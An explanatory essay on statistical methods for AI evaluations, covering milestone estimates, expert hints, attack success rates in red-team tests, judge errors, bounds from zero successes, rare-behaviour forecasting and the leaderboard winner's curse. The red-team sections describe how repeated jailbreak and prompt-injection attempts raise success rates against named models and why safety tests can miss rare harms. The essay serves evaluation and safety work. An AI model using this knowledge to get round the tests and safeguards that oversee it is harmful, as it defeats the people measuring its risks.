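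Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent has a 20% chance at each, so its overall success rate is 0.8%. A hundred attempts at the whole task would produce no successes 45% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.89 percentage points. A hundred attempts at each milestone would reduce the standard error to 0.28 points, and it would take about 1,000 attempts at the whole task to match that. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly if the milestone estimates are independent.

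Attempts may not be independent when their starting points come from the agent's own successes. If only five of 100 attempts pass the first milestone, every attempt at the second begins from one of those five. A flaw in one of them then affects about a fifth of the results, much as misunderstanding a passage affects the answers to several test questions about it. Starting from a human-written solution avoids this, but the agent may do better or worse from there than from its own work.

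Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks designed or chosen to have a natural order, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone. They then graded the full attempts in two ways. The strict grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, while the other looked only at the final answer. Some of the results were:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone correct, in order | Final answer correct |
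|---|---|---|---|
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under strict grading, the success rate was inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval for seven of the ten.

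The multiplication itself worked well, as the close match between the first two columns shows. The error arises because

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{success through the milestones}) + P(\text{success by another route})$$

and the method estimates only the first term. In the freon task, which involves calculating quantities of a gas, 33 of the 100 attempts got the right final answer without completing the milestones as prescribed. An agent might complete them in a different order, skip one or find a solution that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

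Some of the seven misses are more convincing than others, because 100 attempts measure the "true" rates only roughly. For the Collatz task and one other, the two estimates differ by about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be luck. The gaps for freon, the scavenger hunt and food sales are much too large to be luck.

The bias is a serious problem for a safety test, where underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it. It is also likely to grow as tasks become more complex. For example, an agent debugging a large program may be able to fix the faults in many orders, but a fixed list of milestones would allow only one. The method is most reliable when every solution has to pass through the same stages.

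### Counting an expert's hints

If an agent can't get past a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes several possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking option number $i$ costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, which converts to a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$. For a task with $k$ steps, the estimate is

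$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

If an expert picks the first option, then the third, then the first again, the agent's estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, these estimates averaged 3% over the ten tasks, compared with an actual success rate of 58%. The easiest task asked the agent to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. Eight steps at a factor of 1/2 would produce almost exactly that estimate, so the expert probably took the first option every time.

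Højmark and colleagues trace the error to a faulty version of importance sampling. In importance sampling, an evaluator makes a rare event more common, then multiplies each result by a weight to correct for the change. The correct weight is the probability of an action without the expert's help divided by its probability with that help. If nearly every option would make progress, the expert changes almost nothing, so the weight should be close to 1, but the expert method never uses a weight above 1/2.

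A rough calculation shows which steps are responsible. Suppose a share $f$ of the options would make progress and the options come in random order. The average factor for the step is then

$$f\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-f)^{i-1}}{i(i+1)}$$

which is always less than $f$. It is 0.47 when 90% of the options would work, 0.31 when half would, and 0.08 when 10% would. The method is therefore nearly right about difficult steps and cuts the estimate almost in half at every easy one. A long task can contain dozens of easy steps.

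No other conversion from bits to probabilities would solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing a message, to the end of an easy task. Each step adds at least one bit, so the easy task eventually has the same total as a hard one, although their success rates are very different.

### Predicting success partway through

A trained model can estimate an agent's chance of success at any point in an attempt, without a fixed list of milestones. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict

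$$Q(s,a) = \operatorname{E}[\text{final result}\mid s, a]$$

which is the average result if an agent in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. When the result is a pass or a fail, this is a probability of success. It is also the agent version of a poker value function.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) prompts a language model to estimate, from the attempt so far, the chance that the agent will finish within its remaining steps if it takes a given action next. The model also judges separately whether the action was useful, and its instructions for this state that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress." Football analysts apply the same principle when they give a missed chance its full xG.

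Researchers disagree about how to label the training data. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, labels every step of an attempt with the final result, so a good first step in a failed attempt counts as a failure. With enough attempts, the model still learns how often such steps lead to success. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead looks for the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and treats the steps before it as sound. Those labels are better for warning that something has gone wrong, but final results are better for luck adjustment because it requires estimating the probability of success.

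In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) studied how well attempts at the same task can be told apart. They collected 50 attempts per task from each of three AI models and used a standard text encoder to convert every action and response into a list of numbers. Simple classifiers and their own model, Precog-RM, then used labeled attempts at a task to predict the results of other attempts at that task. The best AUC for each combination of benchmark and AI model ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

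Those figures are for complete attempts, so the predictor had access to everything except the final grade. They also rely on about 33 labeled attempts at the same task, which alone would give the task's success probability to within about 9 percentage points. With two passes and two fails as examples, Precog-RM did as well as the simpler classifiers did with eight of each. A version that predicts results partway through can stop attempts early during training, which cut computation by up to 47% with little change in performance.

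Predicting which attempt will succeed is harder at the start. Hathidara trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of text-based household tasks. He distinguishes three reasons this confidence might predict the result: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. Only the second helps adjust for luck within a run. Difficulty is the same for every attempt at a task, and repeated runs already measure it.

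After training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. But much of that drop came from learning that success is rare, which improves calibration without distinguishing attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, the step number and output length alone predicted the result with an AUC of about 0.8, because long attempts tend to fail.

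Training made the model better at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail, but not clearly better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the first three steps, the AUC for that comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, depending on the training method. The test had at most 20 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a small gain. In a second environment, TextWorld, training raised this AUC by 0.07 over the first three steps.

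An evaluator could stop attempts halfway and use the predicted probabilities as scores. This would save compute, but as with xG, any error in the predictor would go directly into the score.

### Could the poker correction work for other agents?

Schmid points out that AIVAT can be used to evaluate any game, not only poker. The poker papers do not propose applying it to agents that write software or use websites, so that application is an inference from the method.

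The evaluator would need the probabilities of the chance events. In an agent task, many of these events are the model's own random choices, and an evaluator who runs the model can draw them again. At a given step, the evaluator has the model generate $M$ alternative actions from exactly the same situation, without carrying them out. With a value function $u$ chosen in advance, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u(a_i) - u(o)$$

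The alternatives $a_i$ come from the same distribution as the action $o$ that the agent took, so the correction averages to zero even if $u$ is badly wrong. The evaluator needs to be able to sample from this distribution but doesn't need to know any of its probabilities.

Suppose an agent chooses a good plan in 30% of attempts and a poor plan in the rest. The good plan succeeds 80% of the time and the poor plan 20%. The overall success probability is 0.38, and a single pass or fail has a variance of 0.236, of which the choice of plan accounts for 0.076. Correcting for that choice, with correct values and ten alternative plans per attempt, reduces the variance to 0.168. Without the correction, the evaluator would need about 40% more attempts for the same precision, while generating the ten alternatives might add little to the compute needed for a long task. If the value function swapped the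 two plans' values, the average would stay at 0.38 but the variance would roughly double.

Luck may build up over hundreds of small differences in wording rather than come from one obvious choice, and the evaluator would then need corrections at many steps. Correcting for luck is easier when the evaluator can repeat an event, such as a simulated customer's reply. Some events, such as a change to a live website, can't be repeated.

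The saving would depend on how well the value function separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In Hathidara's experiment, the AUC was about 0.6 in the early steps, which suggests that correcting those steps would currently remove little of the noise. Gill and colleagues' results for complete attempts are more encouraging, but they don't show how much of the luck a predictor could assign to particular steps.

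## What one red-team success, or none, shows

In a red-team test, a judge decides whether each attack on the AI model succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

People often argue over a single red-team result but rarely over a single benchmark item. A developer may dismiss one success in thousands of attempts as a fluke, or present a test with no successes as proof that a model is safe. Whether either response is reasonable depends on the claim in dispute and on what the success rate was meant to estimate.

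### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define. The definition covers which behavior counts as a success, which population of attack goals the test represents, and what the attacker may do. Two rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of their quantities and it makes sense to compare those quantities. In the paper's medical analogy, nobody would compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part.

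Most red-team success rates measure the share of an attacker's goals that were met, and many testers count a goal as met if any one of several attempts works. In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method drew 392 responses for each goal and kept the most promising, while the older method got only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

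Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two Llama 2 models with 100 goals, drawing 49 responses per goal under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of goals with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

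They also repeated plain requests 50 times, with no attack method, and met 83% of the goals. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best one met 88% against the same model with about as many attempts, and most met less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new attack method that needs 50 attempts should at least meet more goals than 50 plain requests do.

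Red-team results, like benchmark scores, depend on the model's setup. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

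### What repetition does to the rate

With a chance $p$ per attempt, an attacker succeeds at least once in $N$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, the formula for pass@k. If $p$ is 2%, 50 attempts give $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. That figure assumes that every goal has the same 2% chance. As with pass@k, the result depends on how the chances are spread:

| Chance per attempt | Goals met in 1 attempt | Goals met within 50 attempts |
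|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half the goals, 0 for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 20% for a tenth of the goals, 0 for the rest | 2% | 10% |

Real results fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against this older Anthropic model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100.

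Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences by assuming that the chances per attempt follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution across goals. For large $N$, the success rate is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how fast the remaining goals fall. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the share of unmet goals, and at $\alpha = 0.25$, 16 times as many.

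Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 100 attempts per goal and predicted the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The beta distribution is still an assumption, and it does not fit every case well. A beta distribution fitted to the Opus 4.5 success rates at one and 100 attempts gives about 28% at ten attempts, but the actual rate was 33.6%.

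The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A developer worried about occasional misuse by ordinary users should therefore look at the success rate over one or a few attempts. The rate over thousands is more relevant if the concern is an attacker with an automated system.

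### When the judge is wrong

Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true success rate. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it recognizes, is 76% on the first model and 90% on the second, while its false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures it counts as successes, is 16% on the first and 30% on the second. More attempts would only make the false difference look more certain. An evaluator who knows both rates can recover the true success rate as (measured rate −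 FPR)/(TPR − FPR), but has to measure them separately for each model, which few red-team studies do.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. The measured success rate is then about 1.1%, and about eleven out of twelve reported successes are false.

Repeating a request makes a false alarm more likely, because the judge could wrongly flag any of the responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open models, without any attack method. With a single response at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses, the judge had flagged at least one answer to 74.0% of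 requests for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Some of these are probably false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, with its mistakes spread evenly, would report a success on 63% of requests even if every response were safe.

The test goals can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had presented as violations of a company's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy clearly allowed. A model that answered those two would get a higher attack success rate without being any less safe.

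### When attackers adapt

A skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the attempts are not independent. The chance of success may rise as the attacker finds out what the model resists, or stay near zero if the attacker keeps trying variations on a hopeless idea. In both cases, $1-(1-p)^N$ gives the wrong probability of at least one success in $N$ attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends counting a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and use no information from the first. If three of ten such campaigns succeed, the estimated success rate is 30% per campaign, however many messages each one took.

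Even a test with fixed prompts can leave it unclear whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Four of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that produce at least one harmful response in five. Users receive one response at a time, and readers cannot calculate the rate of harm per response from the published figures.

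### One success

A confirmed success proves that the model can produce the behavior under the tested conditions, even if the success was lucky. Similarly, a goal from the halfway line may be a fluke, but it shows that scoring from there is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teamers often look for this kind of "existence proof" without trying to measure a rate.

A developer can still dispute whether the success was real. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available. If Anthropic is right, the attempt was misjudged as a success, and there is no success to attribute to luck.

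For a language model, however, knowing that a behavior is possible is not very informative, because a model that chooses its words at random gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A success within a limited number of attempts is more useful because it shows that the probability is probably not tiny. One success in 500 independent attempts gives a 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.1% for the success rate. The upper end is about 220 times the lower end, so the rate is still almost unknown, but one in a billion is no longer plausible.

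Testers who stop at the first success tend to overestimate how often the behavior occurs. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and each tester estimates it as one divided by the number of attempts. Some testers succeed early by luck and report very high rates, so the average estimate is 0.69%, nearly seven times too high. To get an unbiased estimate, testers need to run a fixed number of new attempts and leave out the original success, as an evaluator does when rechecking a surprising benchmark pass.

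Failing to reproduce a success doesn't show that it never happened. If the true success rate is 2%, 50 new attempts will all fail 36% of the time.

The existence argument is much weaker against claims about averages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a 520-prompt test used to judge whether a model's rate of harmful responses is 1% or 0.5%. The expected number of harmful responses is 5.2 at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower. Exactly one harmful response is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, so that result is evidence for the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is weak evidence for the higher rate, where it is only 1.5 times as likely.

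One red-team success disproves the claim that a model cannot be made to do something, but it hardly affects the claim that the model refuses 99% of the time. Both claims can matter for safety. If a single success would do serious harm, the important number is the success rate multiplied by the expected number of attempts. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a million attempts would produce ten successes on average.

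### No successes

Some researchers call a red-team test with no successes a clean sheet, the football term for a match in which a team concedes no goals. A clean sheet limits how high the success probability could plausibly be, but it does not show that the probability is zero.

If the probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

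$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. No successes in 520 attempts give a bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 give 0.14%. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million attempts with no successes. The bound is the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, and the true rate may be far below it.

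The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share in which attacks would succeed. The same article gives a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The tests differ, but the results show that zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a rate that would matter to someone whose agent encounters thousands of attacks.

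Finding no harmful responses is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have produced some. In the 520-prompt test, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to produce none as a model with a rate of 1%. At rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, the ratio is only 1.03, because both models would almost certainly produce none.

The quality of the attack matters for the same reason. A clean sheet is weak evidence of good goalkeeping if the opponents had no good chances. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one. With fixed prompts, equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would require about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response.

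A failed attack can be weak evidence of safety even if the attack usually succeeds against unsafe models. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row are less than eight times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the weakness, but according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, almost none report it.

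These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. If the test prompts come from a narrow set, real users may send very different ones, and a test with no successful attacks puts no upper bound on how often those would succeed.

### Forty failures in a longer task

The rule of three becomes more complicated when an agent needs several successes to do harm. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that use the milestone method, where an evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state at each stage of a task. In one published test, the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts that agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

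The forty failures leave a range of success probabilities plausible. At 97.5% confidence, the combination that makes four successes in a row most likely has the same probability $p$ at every milestone, with

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.088$$

What this means for the whole task depends on what a failed attempt costs the agent.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In $B$ attempts, such a run can end at any of $B-3$ attempts, from the fourth to the last. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most $(B-3)p^4$. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185.

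If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, which don't have to be consecutive. With $p = 0.088$, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty failures support the 1% bound for at most ten attempts. After 169 attempts, an agent with those probabilities would almost certainly have finished.

The gap is even larger for long campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that to bound the risk at 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester would need to observe about 1,200 failures if every failure resets the agent, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves its files between attempts will often be closer to the second case.

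These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The agent must pass the milestones in order and have no other route to the goal, but Højmark and colleagues found that agents often reach the right answer without completing the prescribed milestones. The tester must also fix the number of attempts in advance, and the attempts must be independent.

The most demanding assumption is that, after the test, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever it has done so far. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this, as would a hidden cause that affects a whole campaign. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent has everything it needs and passes every milestone, while in the rest it passes none. Separate tests would show a 5% chance at each of two milestones, which suggests a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts,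 but the true chance is 5%. The milestone test can't be used to check whether the assumption holds.

### Measuring how close a failure came

Counting failed attacks treats a prompt that almost worked the same as one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this by giving each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. An evaluator can estimate this probability from repeated runs or, if the behavior is one specific piece of text, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

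Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast problems that a test is too small to contain. A developer might test 1,000 queries before release, after which users send millions. The most dangerous of those millions will probably have a higher elicitation probability than anything in the test. The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
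2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, estimate the share $S$ of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $Q(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of $S$ is nearly linear in the score once the score is high enough.

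Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The values of $-\ln p$ at these thresholds are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the query ten times rarer divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. If this pattern continues, $-\ln p$ is 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably not have elicited the behavior, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would elicit it about once in 60 tries.

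Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that sought dangerous information. They compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
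|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value, which is the worse error for safety, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

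Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic version with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole responses and checking them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so a different sample of test queries can change them considerably. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, with far fewer queries than the billions that a popular model receives.

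### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The method is meant for much longer extrapolations than this.

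They trace such errors to two causes besides random noise. The scores may follow a curve instead of a line, or deployment may contain a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, while a million deployment queries will include about 100. If the model's behavior on these rare queries is unrelated to its behavior on common ones, no method can forecast the risk from them.

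Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the extrapolation accurate, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a language model must protect a password, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. The method can help a developer who is still training a model, but not an outside evaluator testing a finished one.

Other researchers have made elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create a less safe version of the model, sample $k$ responses from it, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

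$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of response $x_i$ under the original and the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ gives each response the correct weight, which expert best-of-N lacks. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

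*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also aims to produce precise estimates for individual events and suggests using them as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead predicts a minimum number of responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evaluators can use without access to a model's internals. They raise the threshold for bad behavior in steps, concentrate on the prompts that passed the last step, and multiply the conditional probabilities, much as the milestone method does for stages of a task. The paper estimates how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 queries per model. The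 prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but don't predict how often users will see the behavior.

Predicting what users will see requires realistic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes earlier conversations with users, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next response. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to record predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior. When a behavior's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline of deliberately difficult prompts.

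Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. Replaying conversations can't measure behaviors too rare to appear in the sample, and it is hard to apply to agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that change. The main advantage of replaying conversations is that the developer can compare each predicted rate with what happens after release, which is how analysts check whether xG is calibrated.

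## Why a top leaderboard score is partly luck

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be higher than the winner's true capability, because a model can come first through capability, luck, or both. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder was often the company that had overestimated the oil by the most. Taking the top score at face value is similar to the mistake testers make when they stop at the first red-team success. They overestimate how often the behavior occurs because their stopping point depended on the result.

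### Ten equal models

Suppose we run ten models with the same success probabilities once each on the earlier test of 50 easy and 50 hard items. Each has an expected score of 60, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points from run-to-run noise. The highest of the ten scores will be about 66 on average, even though no model is better than any other.

For $k$ equal models whose scores vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected excess of the top score is $c_k\sigma$. Here $c_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With the same mix of easy and hard items, the expected excess in percentage points is:

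| Models | 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of models, and it halves when the test is four times as long. Only noise that differs between the models contributes to it. An unusually easy set of items, for example, would raise all ten scores together and wouldn't affect which one came first.

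Luck also distorts the rest of the ranking. In the 100-item test with ten equal models, on average the second-highest score is 3.9 points too high and the lowest is 6 points too low.

Real models differ in capability, which weakens the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. If the true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winning score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the better model almost always wins, and the winning score is only 0.01 points too high on average. The effect is therefore worst when many models are close together at the top.

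### Estimating the winner's luck

Nobody knows how close the true capabilities of real models are, so the size of the excess has to come from the results themselves. Xu and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, a method that treats the observed tasks as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from them. They start with a table that shows how every model did on each of $N$ tasks:

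1. Draw $m$ tasks at random from the table, where $m$ is smaller than $N$. The same task may come up more than once. Keep all the models' results on each task together, so that a hard task remains hard for everyone.
2. Rank the models by their scores on these $m$ tasks.
3. Take the model that came first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the $m$ tasks. This is the winner's excess in that draw.
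4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excesses.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

In symbols, the adjustment for first place is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(s^{(j)}_{w_j} - s_{w_j}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of draws, $w_j$ is the winner of draw $j$, $s^{(j)}_{w_j}$ is its score in that draw and $s_{w_j}$ is its score on the full benchmark. The same calculation for second place, third place and so on gives an adjustment for every position.

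Fewer tasks are drawn because some of the gaps on the real leaderboard are themselves due to luck. Suppose two equally good models happened to score 79% and 77%. Full-size draws would be made as if the two-point gap were real, so the first model would win too often and the estimated excess would be too small. Smaller draws add noise without changing the average gap, so the second model wins more often.

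However, small draws also blur real gaps. In the example with success rates of 50% and 60%, the method subtracts 0.18 points when it should subtract almost nothing. Xu and colleagues use $m = N^{0.9}$, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500. Their theory requires $m$ to be a shrinking share of $N$ as benchmarks grow, but it doesn't determine the best $m$ for a given benchmark.

### Thirteen models in first place

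Xu and colleagues applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, each a model together with its scaffold. Two entries, both running Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place at 79.2%. The method subtracts 1.12 points for first place and less for second. Because the two entries tied, each loses the average of the two adjustments, 0.90 points, and falls to 78.3%. The third entry falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' margin shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

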